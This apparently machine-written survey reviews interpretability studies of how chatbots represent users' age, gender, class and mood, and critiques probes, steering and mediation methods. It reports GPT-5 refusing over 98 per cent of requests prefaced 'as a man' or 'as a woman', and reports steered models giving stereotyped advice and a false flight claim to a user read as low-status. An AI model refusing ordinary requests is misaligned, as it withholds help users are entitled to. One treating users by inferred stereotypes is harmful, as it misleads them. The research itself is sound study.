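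The researcher should also run the swap in the other direction, putting the upset user model into calm conversations. If the effects of the user model and the wording simply add, the apology rate should rise from 40 to 58 per cent. If it rises only to 45, the user model matters mainly when the wording is also distressed, and the statement that 18 points "pass through the user model" holds only for upset messages.

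### Mediation by the user model in real chatbots

In the 2025 workshop paper *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to several open-weight chatbots, whose parameters anyone can download. They studied four user traits, which were age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. There are few real conversations in which the users' traits are known, so the researchers had ChatGPT and Llama models play the users. They initially included a non-binary gender category but dropped it because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

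They measured two links. To measure the link from message to user model, they used linear probes, which separated the groups of users accurately. To see which words mattered, they deleted words one at a time and recorded how much the probe's output changed. Probes trained on the artificial users also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5 per cent accuracy, without further training. This is good evidence that the probes had learned more than patterns specific to the models playing the users.

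It is weaker evidence that the chatbots had formed a user model, because *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that wording alone predicts the traits about as well as probes do in the conversations from the group's earlier *Designing a Dashboard*. Chen and colleagues call the analysis delicate because it relies on subtle cues surrounded by confounding variables. In their lecture, Viégas and Wattenberg, two of the paper's authors, describe one check, which was to repeat the Rolls-Royce comparison with car brands ranging from cheap to expensive.

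To test whether the user model affects replies, Chen and colleagues moved the activations along the probe's direction while the chatbots answered 120 requests. The edits changed the replies greatly and had the same effects as stating the trait in the prompt. As the researchers gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, a chatbot suggested increasingly expensive items. This gradual change is hard to explain as damage to the model from the edits. Comparing the edits with a stated trait also helps gauge the size of their effect, although most users give weaker cues than a plain statement.

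In one example from the lecture, a user in Boston asked how to get to Hawaii. With the model's representation of the user's status set to middle, the chatbot mentioned airlines with direct or connecting flights. With it set to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights. Flight schedules do not depend on a passenger's income, so the edit changed a factual claim as well as the style.

The paper makes a strong case that these chatbots can use their user models. However, it provides separate evidence that a user's wording affects the user model and that the user model affects the reply, so it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary difference between replies is due to the user model. A real user's mention of a cheap car might shift the probe's reading only slightly, while the edit shifts it a long way. Estimating the user model's share requires changing the wording while holding the user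 model fixed, as in the invented example. The requests also called for advice and recommendations, so the results can't be assumed to apply to apologies or to a passing mood.

### When a probe finds the wrong direction

Steering and narrow swaps both need a direction, which usually comes from a probe's weights. Emneby and colleagues show that a probe can predict a property well and still supply a direction that the model doesn't use. They ran 8,000 prompts through Llama-2-7B, each consisting of a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. Earlier research had found a direction that controls this answer, which showed that the model uses the information. A failed edit would therefore count against the probe.

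They compared three ways of finding the direction. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression also discourages large weights by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to that error. Distributed alignment search adjusts the direction until swaps along it change the model's answer in the right way, without using prediction error.

Researchers have tested a direction by taking the model's activations for two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and copying the component along that direction from the second person's activations into the first's. If the model uses that direction, its answer for the first person's birth year should move towards the 1980s.

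| Method | Error in predicting birth year | Error in the model's answer after the swap | Angle to the alignment-search direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The best predictor was useless for editing. Its error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap, and its direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction that works for editing.

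The explanation is a matter of dividing by small numbers. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If the researchers choose axes along which the variation is uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each axis is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between the activations on that axis and birth year, σ² is the variance of the activations on it, and n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. Suppose an axis has nothing to do with birth year, and birth year is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Chance will still produce a covariance of about σ/√n, and so a weight of about 1/(σ√n). With 8,000 examples that is 0.01 when σ is 1, but 11 when σ is 0.001. The probe therefore points mostly along quiet axes that the model does not use. The ridge penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor away from zero, although too large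 a penalty made the edits worse again.

Testing the probe on new examples would have revealed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's error on held-out prompts rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. The same test would not have revealed it in a toy transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied. In that model, the least-squares probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe, but editing along the least-squares direction had almost no effect.

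These results come from one full-sized language model and a numerical fact about famous people. Most probes for user traits are classifiers, to which the theory does not directly apply, and even the best directions only halved the error. Still, the results affect how to interpret a failed edit. If pushing along a probe's "upset" direction leaves the apology unchanged, the model may encode the user's mood without using it, or the probe may have missed the direction the model uses. Better labels, such as the model's own answers about its user in Holmov and colleagues' belief self-distillation, would not by themselves settle which explanation is right.

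Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by how well the edits work. This is straightforward for birth years, because the correct decade is known. But nobody knows how often the model should apologize after its representation of the user is edited, and a researcher who chose the penalty that changed the apology rate the most would bias her test toward finding an effect. She could instead choose the penalty by whether the edit changes the model's answer to "Does this user seem upset?" before counting apologies.

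The same circularity limits a method that doesn't use probes. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, worry that a probe's own boundary may not match how the model encodes a property. They instead adjust the activations in whatever way most raises the probability of one next word over another, such as "are" over "is". This suits grammar, where a plural subject requires "are". But an edit designed to produce "sorry" would produce it whether or not the model normally apologises because of the user's mood.

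### Controls for a convincing study

A study of apologies that relied on edits to the user model would need at least these controls:

- Several random edits, each of the same size as the real one. A single random direction may happen to be harmless or harmful. Random edits are also a lenient test, because in a stream of 4,096 numbers a random direction typically overlaps with any particular direction by only about 1/64, and so may miss everything the model uses.
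- An edit of the same size to a trait that should not matter for the apology, such as whether the user prefers tea or coffee. Unlike a random direction, this one carries information that the model has actually encoded. If it softens the apology as much as an edit to mood does, the model is probably reacting to being edited.
- A check for side effects on other traits. Distress and youth may go together in the training conversations, so an edit from "upset" to "calm" might also turn a student into an accountant. Khorasani and colleagues score edits for completeness, meaning whether the intended property changed, and for selectivity, meaning whether the others stayed put, and combine the scores with a harmonic mean. An edit with 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for selectivity gets only 0.45 overall.
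- A check that the replies are still fluent and correct. A strong edit can make a model repeat itself or lose the thread, and a garbled reply may contain no apology for reasons unrelated to mood. The corrected total should also still be 2,105.
- A judge who does not know which edit produced which reply. The judge, whether a person or another model, should see the reply without the user's message, since "I see the mistake" may sound kinder after a desperate plea than after a curt correction. The researchers should also decide beforehand whether a phrase like "my mistake" counts as an apology.

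## Age, gender, education and social class

Research on the user models of chatbots largely began with *Designing a Dashboard*, in which Chen and colleagues looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in one model, Llama-2-Chat-13B. As in their later mediation study, they trained the probes on conversations with role-played users. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote all 13,900 conversations, following instructions to make a given trait show, such as "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." GPT-4's guesses from the finished conversations matched the assigned age in 88 per cent of cases, gender in 93 per cent and socioeconomic status in 95 per cent, but it could not judge education unless the user had stated it.

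The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For a reading probe, they ended the conversation with an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, "I think the gender of this user is", and took the activations at its last token. For a control probe, they took the activations at the last token of the user's message, just before the chatbot replies. On new conversations, the reading probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 and the control probes 0.91 to 0.96. The control probes are more relevant to apology because the unfinished sentence prompts the model to work out the trait, and ordinary conversations contain no such prompt.

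To test steering, the researchers wrote 30 questions per trait whose answers might depend on it, such as "What should I wear on a first date?" for gender. The model answered each question twice with its activations pushed in different directions, for example once towards "female" and once towards "male", and GPT-4 picked the reply better suited to one of the two. GPT-4 picked the intended reply for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions when the push followed a control probe's weights, and for 80 to 93 per cent when an equally large push followed a reading probe's weights. The reading probes were therefore less effective for steering, even though they read the traits more accurately. Emneby and colleagues found a similar pattern with their most accurate probes for birth year.

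Steering changed both what the chatbot recommended and how it spoke. For a user with little schooling, it described DNA as "a special book" and RNA as a delivery boy, while for a graduate it gave a textbook account of transcription. It greeted adolescents with "Hey there!" and suggested birdwatching to older adults. When asked for three car brands, it told a lower-class user to think about budget and named none. It addressed an upper-class user as "sir/madam" and listed Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi. Steering with the reading probe's direction also produced luxury brands but left the greeting unchanged. An edit can therefore change a reply's content without changing its tone, which is a reason to measure the two separately when studying apologies.

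### How much the wording gives away

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg calculated the text floor for these traits by training a simple classifier on the conversations that Chen and colleagues released. The classifier used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short character strings.

| Trait | Reading probe | Control probe | Text floor | Steering success, control direction | Steering success, reading direction |
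|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 97% | 93% |

All four reading probes lie within the floor's margin of error, and all four control probes fall below the floor. To put such comparisons on a common scale, Garg divides the probe's lead over the floor by the largest lead it could have had:

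normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full text. Nobody knows it for these conversations, so Garg sets it at 1, which can only lower a positive score. For gender, the rounded figures give

(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

Garg's published score, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.27, so the probe recovers about a quarter of what the classifier missed. That is only two percentage points, or about ten of the 480 gender conversations in the probe's test set. The floor is also uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and the score would be 0.45 at the lower end and zero at the upper end. The other traits leave even less room above the floor, and the education control probe scores −1.17, mostly because the calculation divides by a very small number. Garg therefore recommends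 comparing the raw accuracies here.

The classifier did just as well when it was given only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues are in what the role-played users wrote. Some of these cues are specific to the model playing the user. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 0.76 for gender, 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. A probe trained on both sources, as the published ones were, could have learned the same stylistic patterns.

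Chen and colleagues found that their probes' accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones, which they took as evidence that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. The rise suggests that the model's processing makes the traits easier to detect. But word counts predict the traits about as well, so the rise doesn't show that the model has inferred anything beyond what word counts reveal.

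The researchers also tested the probes on real Reddit users, as they did in the mediation study, and this evidence is more helpful. From five comments by each of 3,044 people, the reading probe identified gender with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 (chance is 0.5). The control probe, which was trained on requests to a chatbot rather than comments like these, reached only 0.70. Garg did not calculate a text floor for these comments, so it is unclear how close a word counter could come to 0.85.

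Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model nor rule one out. The role-played users were written to reveal their traits, so a classifier would almost certainly find them, and a model that did represent its users would get the same high scores. A better test would use conversations from which a thoughtful reader could infer the trait but a classifier based on word counts could not.

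### What steering adds

The same objection does not apply to the steering results, because both replies answered the same question. The control probes all predicted their traits less accurately than the text classifier, yet steering with their weights changed nearly all the replies as intended. A probe's accuracy relative to the text classifier is evidently a poor guide to whether its direction can influence a reply.

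These success rates still overstate how much the traits matter in everyday use. Chen and colleagues chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the trait, and GPT-4 had to choose one reply even if the difference was slight. They also shifted the activations in ten successive layers. As in the mediation study, this may be a much larger change than a real user's messages cause.

Their user study gives some idea of what happens without steering. Nineteen people asked the chatbot for advice on outfits, trips and exercise, mostly with the probes' readings visible on a dashboard. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70 per cent) than for women (59 per cent). One woman wrote that she didn't own any dresses, and the probes then classed her as a man with some schooling.

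The probe's errors are more interesting than its accuracy because they show its reading matching the model's unedited reply when the user's real trait did not. The model kept suggesting dresses to one man who had said nothing about his gender, and the dashboard showed that the probe read him as female. The probe may have correctly detected what the model had inferred, even though the user was a man. The researchers saw several cases like this, but they are anecdotes, and the man's wording could have caused both the probe's reading and the dress suggestions without one leading to the other.

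### Miso soup and other stereotyped cues

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, also point out that the models that wrote the role-played conversations conveyed traits mostly through stereotypes. A probe trained on those conversations therefore cannot be used to study how stereotypes affect a model's representation of the user. Neplenbroek et al. instead built 14,000 conversations from templates, which let them control exactly what each user revealed, and tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

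Each user began with an introduction that either stated a trait ("I am a 16-year-old") or revealed nothing. The user then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends in six further rounds. The items were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. The researchers trained their probes on the introductions alone, with an extra class for "no information". Garg's objection applies much less to this design, because a classifier based on word counts and trained on the same introductions would have had no data linking miso soup to any group.

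The stereotypes had a large effect on some models. When a user had stated no race, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4 per cent of the neutral conversations and 98.8 per cent of those with stereotypically Asian items. In Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. But when the user asked "What is my race?", the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group. Chen and colleagues had found similar behaviour in Llama-2-Chat, which declined to guess the user's gender in 88 per cent of conversations, although its middle layers could contain the right answer.

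Indirect questions revealed more. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, Llama wrote a story about the user's "culture" that featured Korean street food and K-pop. This fits the kind of revealed belief that Choi and colleagues look for, but the mention of miso soup could also have led to Korean street food through topic association, without any inference about the user. The design can't fully separate these explanations because users always described their own tastes, never a friend's. The age probes give another reason for caution. In neutral conversations with users of unstated age, the readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", although talk of bread and watching films doesn't clearly suggest a child.

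Stating a trait reduced the influence of stereotypes but did not remove it. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time when users stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another. Gemma's readings sometimes matched the stereotype rather than the user's statement, for instance for white and non-binary users. For gender, Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped group more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

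Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to undo the stereotypes by steering. When they pushed the activations towards the group the user had stated, the models again gave that group the highest probability at the end of the conversation in more than 77 per cent of cases, and their answers mentioned it more often. However, as the push grew stronger, the answers eventually consisted only of the group's name. The steering direction may therefore carry the word "female", for example, as well as the information that the user is female, and counting mentions of the group does not distinguish the two.

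Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often, possibly because the probe learned this class from introductions that stated nothing. The features that distinguish those introductions may not be the ones that would make a model disregard a cue such as miso soup. A study of apologies may therefore not be able to steer a model towards "no particular user". Researchers who want a neutral comparison may do better to copy activations from a neutral conversation.

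### Names, occupations and career advice

People usually give a chatbot ordinary clues about themselves, such as a name or a job, rather than a run of stereotypes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, studied such clues in four models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B. They trained probes for gender, race and class on 2,500 messages in which users stated their traits outright. Each message also mentioned someone with different traits, as in "I'm poor" followed by "my neighbor is rich", so that the probes would have to distinguish the user's traits from the other person's. This addresses the Rolls-Royce problem that Viégas and Wattenberg raised.

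The researchers scored the probes by AUC, which for gender is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. AUC exceeded 0.98 for every trait in the three larger models and 0.92 in OLMo. The researchers then tested the probes on clues that were absent from their training. Magistral's probes had an AUC of 0.989 for predicting the gender that the US census associates with a first name from that name alone, and 0.984 for predicting race from surnames.

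The researchers compared the probes' readings for 50 jobs with US labour statistics. The rank correlation between the gender reading and the share of women in the job was 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. Class readings correlated less strongly with hourly wages, at 0.70 for GPT-OSS and about 0.4 for the other two. Because OLMo's training text is public, the researchers could also check a likely source of the association. They labelled the gender of people doing various jobs in a sample of that text, and the share of women in each job correlated with OLMo's gender readings at 0.80.

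A bookkeeper who mentions her job will therefore shift a probe's reading of her gender and class, whether or not she fits the statistics for that job. To test whether the race, gender and class directions affect output, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered the models along them while asking for guesses about the user. Steering along the race direction changed the guessed country of the user's parents between Nigeria and France, the gender direction changed the guessed first name between Luna and Max, and the class direction changed the guessed home between the South Bronx and Manhattan. These results show that the models can use the directions when asked about the user, but not whether they use them when giving advice.

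The experiment on career advice measured behaviour but not activations. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS had to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one for a user, across 200 pairs of jobs. The only clue to the user's gender was their sport, named in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) in a note imitating a chatbot's saved memory. According to the paper's text, GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7 per cent of cases when the sport was associated with men and 62.5 per cent when it was associated with women. The chart's caption instead labels these figures as shares of stereotypical recommendations. If the caption is right, GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically female job in 62.5 per cent of cases when the sport was associated with women, and the gap between the two groups is larger than the text suggests.

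GPT-5 also refused more than 98 per cent of requests that began "as a man" or "as a woman", asking for more context instead. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti infer that the model avoids reasoning from a stated gender but acts on one it has inferred. Their evidence does not establish this. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's parameters, so they could not examine its activations, and the model might suggest plumbing to a user who mentions boxing without inferring the user's gender. They could have tested for this in GPT-OSS, which is open, by keeping the sport in the prompt and editing only the gender direction. Without that experiment, the career results could reflect either a model of the user or an association between sports and jobs. The researchers describe the links between training data, representations and outputs as correlational.

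### The same trait, conveyed in different ways

If a model's replies depended on an inferred trait, it should matter little how the trait was conveyed. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested this with seven models and about 10.5 million replies. They conveyed a user's age, gender or race in six ways: a name or an explicit statement of the trait, each in either the system prompt or the user's message, and an earlier conversation written by either a real person from the group or a language model. They did not study education or class.

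The questions covered eight tasks, including medical and legal advice, salaries and judgments of who was at fault in a dispute. With three traits, that made 24 combinations of task and trait. The differences between groups depended heavily on the cue. They were statistically significant in 20 of the 24 combinations when the user stated the trait, in 9 when the model saw a real person's earlier conversation, and in only 1 when the system prompt contained a name. Overall, results from different cues were still highly correlated (0.91 to 0.96), but most of that correlation could come from the questions, since a question that gets a "yes" with one cue will usually get a "yes" with another.

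Even when several cues had an effect, the effects rarely matched. Real conversations made a difference in nine of the combinations, and another cue produced the same set of significant differences between groups in only two of those nine. On some tasks, real conversations and explicit statements shifted the results for Black and white users in opposite directions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that replies to different groups under one cue were more alike than replies to the same group under different cues. It recommends treating apparent effects of race or gender as responses to particular signals, such as a dialect or a name.

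Weeber and colleagues suggest that models do not connect a name or a conversation history to the same internal representation as an explicit statement. They did not examine activations, however, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes, trained on explicit statements, classified names almost perfectly, which suggests that some models do make the connection. The two findings are compatible if models often do not use the representation. For example, a name might activate "female" in a model that does not use it when judging a medical claim. An explicit statement would have more influence because, as Weeber and colleagues also suggest, people seldom mention their age before asking a question unless they want it taken into account. A model that gives such statements more weight is following a convention of human conversation.

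In studies of apologies, writing "I am a 20-year-old student" into the prompt is a poor substitute for the clues in a real student's message, because it could produce an effect that those clues never do.

### Locating and removing the influence of a cue

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured activations and replies in the same conversations, which the career experiment had not done. They wrote 50 sets of matched dialogues in which the user either gave hints associated with a race, gender or age group, such as mentioning Kwanzaa, or made neutral remarks in the same places. Every dialogue ended with a request for five films. They ran the dialogues on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

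Two of the nine kinds of hint, those associated with Black users and with children, changed the recommendations of all five models. Hints associated with white users changed none. To find where this happened, the researchers swapped activations between matched dialogues and picked out the layers that carried the effect. They then measured the length of the difference between the two sets of activations at the end of the request, relative to the length of the activations for the request alone:

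s = ‖h(hints) − h(neutral)‖ / ‖h(request alone)‖

The recommendations usually changed more in conversations where s was larger. The correlation reached 0.87 for hints associated with Asian users in Llama-3-8B. On its own this is modest evidence, because a model computes its reply from its activations, and a bigger change in the activations will tend to go with a bigger change in the reply. Since s is a length, it also cannot show what information changed.

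The researchers therefore went on to remove the difference. They averaged it over many conversations to get a direction v of length 1 for each trait, and edited the activations during the reply:

h′ = h − α (v · h) v

With α = 1, this is the deletion used in amnesic probing. On Qwen3-8B, in conversations with hints about both race and age, the edit at α = 5 lowered the share of films associated with the hinted race by 13 percentage points, while an equally large edit in a random direction changed almost nothing. At that strength, however, the edit turns a component of size c into −4c, which pushes strongly the other way instead of only deleting the component. The result therefore shows that the direction can control the recommendations, but not how much of the original effect depended on it.

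The edit also worked better than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics. On Qwen3-8B its effect was up to 9.2 times as large, though in that case the prompt did almost nothing (a shift of 0.006, against 0.055 for the edit). For the other traits and pairings, the ratio was between 2.5 and 6.6. On Mistral-7B, the prompt sometimes moved the recommendations towards the stereotype.

Real users convey several traits at once. When a dialogue hinted at two traits, the film recommendations changed 28 to 38 per cent less than the sum of the changes each trait produced alone. It was difficult to remove one trait's influence without affecting the other's. The targeted kind of film became significantly rarer in seven of 18 attempts, and the other kind stayed the same in only three of those seven. On Mistral, removing the gender direction cut gender-associated films by 17 points and did not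 change race-associated films, but on Qwen3-8B the films associated with race and age declined together.

Yan and colleagues say they have not shown that the models infer anyone's identity. A user who mentions Kwanzaa has also raised a topic, and the model could recommend a film about Black American life because of the topic alone. They also note that some adaptation is welcome, such as suggesting children's films to a user who asks about playground games. The study shows that activations produced by the hints can control what the model recommends, but it leaves open whether those activations amount to a user model.

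### Reassurance and apology

None of these studies measured apologies. None of the 120 questions that Chen and colleagues used for steering involves an error by the chatbot or an objection from the user. One asks how to cope with anxiety, but GPT-4 judged only whether the reply suited a reader with more schooling or one with less. The other experiments counted jobs, films, verdicts or mentions of a group.

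The dispute task that Weeber and colleagues used comes closest to reassurance, because telling users that they were not at fault affirms their conduct. They took 500 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and had the models answer yes or no. Answers differed between groups in 11 of 18 combinations of cue and trait, more than in any other task. Adding any cue about the user lowered the models' agreement with the forum's verdicts, by up to seven percentage points. But agreement falls both when a model excuses someone the forum blamed and when it blames someone the forum excused, so one cannot tell from the scores whether any group got more reassurance.

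A small experiment from 2026 includes one example of reassurance. It used probes like those of Chen and colleagues on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and changed one feature of a message at a time, across 520 pairs of messages. Adding one emoji switched the probe's gender reading in 15 per cent of the relevant messages, always from male to female. The probe already read a neutral question as male with a probability of 0.94, which left little room for a shift towards male.

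In one of these messages, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji switched the gender reading to female, and the reply put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the activations back towards "male", with the emoji still in place, removed that emphasis. Such an edit could separate the effect of the user model from that of the wording. But emojis also changed the mood reading in half of the pairs, and steering towards "male" might also have made the user seem calmer. The experiment covered only one message and included no count of comforting sentences.

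## User traits inferred from ordinary conversations

Most users never tell a chatbot their age or gender, so the model has to infer these traits, and its replies can depend only on what it infers. If it misclassifies 30 of 100 women as men, a probe that detected its inferences perfectly would score only 70 per cent against the women's actual gender. A probe that scored higher would predict the model's replies less well. The probes for age, gender, education and class were trained mostly on traits that researchers had assigned or users had stated. Two groups have since trained their methods on the model's own inferences.

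### Collecting revealed beliefs

To collect a revealed belief about gender, Choi and colleagues, of the research organisation Transluce, end a conversation with a request such as "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?" The chat model answers several times, and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and picks the gender that the chat model seems to have assumed, with "none of the above" among the options. The revealed belief in "female" is the average

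p(female) = (1 / NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ,

where qᵢⱼ is the probability that the judge gives to "female" for answer i when the options are in order j, and there are N answers and M orders.

The request itself can influence the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations, they found only two requests that did not strongly favor one answer, a Wikipedia-style biography box and an obituary. They found no suitable request for any trait other than gender or for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, so their evidence on revealed beliefs in real conversations covers only gender in Llama-3.1-8B. They also kept only the conversations in which both requests revealed the same gender, which removed many cases where the model had no settled belief about the user's gender.

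### A decoder that answers questions about the user

A model's answers to follow-up questions show what it believes but not where those beliefs are represented. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder to read beliefs from the chat model's activations. The decoder is a second language model that takes in those activations and a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and answers in words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this approach and called it LatentQA. The decoder starts as a copy of the chat model. Its input is a row of placeholder question marks followed by the question, and the researchers replace the placeholders' activations with those from the conversation.

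Choi and colleagues generated the many examples with known answers that they needed to train a decoder. They listed 80 kinds of trait, wrote system prompts that revealed a value for each, and paired them with user questions whose answers should depend on it. In one pair, the system prompt described someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asked how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept a pair only if the model's answer revealed the intended value, and did so more strongly than its answer to the same question with an empty system prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, this left about 79,000 of 399,000 pairs. In the rest, either the model did not visibly use the information in the system prompt or the pair was of poor quality.

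The decoder received activations only from the user's question. A question about calories does not mention how often the user exercises, so the decoder had to use information that attention had carried over from the system prompt. A classifier that counted the words in the question could not have done this. The researchers also withheld six kinds of trait, including gender and age group, from some decoders. These decoders still mostly matched or beat asking the model directly for the user's traits.

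The harder test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had also filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder for Llama-3.1-8B identified the user's true gender 61 per cent of the time, and asking the model directly was right 56 per cent of the time. Neither is much better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, in 73 per cent of conversations, and it predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders. This is good evidence that a probe of a model's beliefs should not be trained on users' true traits.

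It is weaker evidence that the decoder was reading a belief already present in the activations. The decoder is a copy of the chat model, so it probably shares the chat model's stereotypes. If it extracted only the conversation's topic from the activations, such as credit card debt, it might guess the same gender as the chat model would when asked for an obituary.

Direct questioning did much worse on the larger model. On PRISM, Llama-3.1-70B gave the right gender 26 per cent of the time when it could answer freely and 6 per cent in multiple-choice form, while its decoder was right 47 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking models what they believe may become less reliable as models become more capable. They also note that gender is sensitive for a chatbot to guess aloud, and the larger model may simply have been better trained not to.

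### Reading from one layer, controlling from all of them

If the decoder reads information that the chat model uses, changing that information should change the chat model's behavior. Choi and colleagues tested this by adjusting the activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder more likely to give a different answer, such as "male" instead of "female". They then put the adjusted activations back into the chat model and checked its revealed belief.

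A decoder that read only layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B was about as good at reading traits as one that read every layer, but it was poor at controlling the chat model's behaviour on every trait. The one-layer decoder's own answer switched to the target, while the chat model's behaviour changed much less. With the all-layer decoder, the chat model's behaviour usually changed to match the target too.

Choi and colleagues report this difference without explaining it. One likely reason is that, by layer 15, attention has already copied information from the user's message to later positions, where editing the message's activations at that layer can't change it. This can't be the whole explanation, because another version of the decoder worked with attention's keys and values in every layer and also failed at control. (Keys help determine which positions attention draws on, and values are the numbers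 it copies from them.) The adjustments may also exploit quirks of the decoder, since they only have to change its answer, and among thousands of numbers there may be many ways to do that without affecting the chat model. The most accurate probes for birth year had a similar fault.

A further experiment suggests that the problem was with the adjustments, not with what the decoder read. The researchers identified 14 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that strongly influenced whether it treated a user as French, and similar sets for India and South Korea. They then increased these neurons' activations while keeping the user's message the same. The chat model became more likely to name the corresponding country, and both decoders' answers changed to match, although neither had been trained on edits of this kind. The one-layer decoder was therefore reading something connected to the model's behaviour, even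 though it was no use for changing that behaviour.

### The user as 128 numbers

Holmov and colleagues trained one small representation for both reading and editing. Their method, belief self-distillation, uses two copies of the same chat model, and the parameters of both stay fixed. It has four steps:

1. After a conversation c, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the user. For each attribute a, its answers give a probability distribution b over the options.
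2. The first copy processes the conversation without any questions. A matrix A compresses its activations at one layer and the last token into a user vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. The second copy sees a question about the user but never the conversation. A matrix B turns the user vector back into full-sized activations, which are added to the second copy's own: h′ = h + Bv.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers, b̂, match b.

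The loss that training minimises is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over conversations and attributes:

L = average of Σᵢ bᵢ log(bᵢ / b̂ᵢ)

Suppose the model gives an 80 per cent chance that the anxious student is tolerant of AI errors. If the second copy also gives 80 per cent, the loss for that question is zero. At 50 per cent the loss is 0.19, and at 20 per cent it is 0.83. The second copy's only information about the student comes from the 128 numbers, so the only way to lower the loss is to encode in them what the model has inferred about her.

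The method covers 13 attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight describe how the user thinks and deals with the chatbot: trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, interaction style, intent, complexity of reasoning, preferred kind of evidence, whether the user seeks truth, confirmation or persuasion, and perceived emotional state (neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited). Several of these attributes could plausibly affect an apology, but the list does not include whether the user wants comfort.

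Holmov and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Compressing the activations into a user vector a thirty-second of their size lost little information. On Llama, probes predicting the model's beliefs from the user vector had a macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.70 from the full activations and 0.32 from random vectors. Macro-F1 is an accuracy score that weights rare and common answers equally.

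The user vector changed the model's beliefs far more effectively than ordinary steering did. Both methods steered along the difference between two groups' averages, such as the average for users the model believed to be male and the average for those it believed to be female. The table shows how often each method, at its best strength, flipped the model's multiple-choice answers.

| Model | Steering with the user vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
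|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison gives the user vector an advantage because the vector was trained to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, which is what the flip rate measures. Ordinary steering had no such training. The evidence that the edits also change ordinary text consists mainly of examples in which an edit changed the main character of a story or the film the model recommended.

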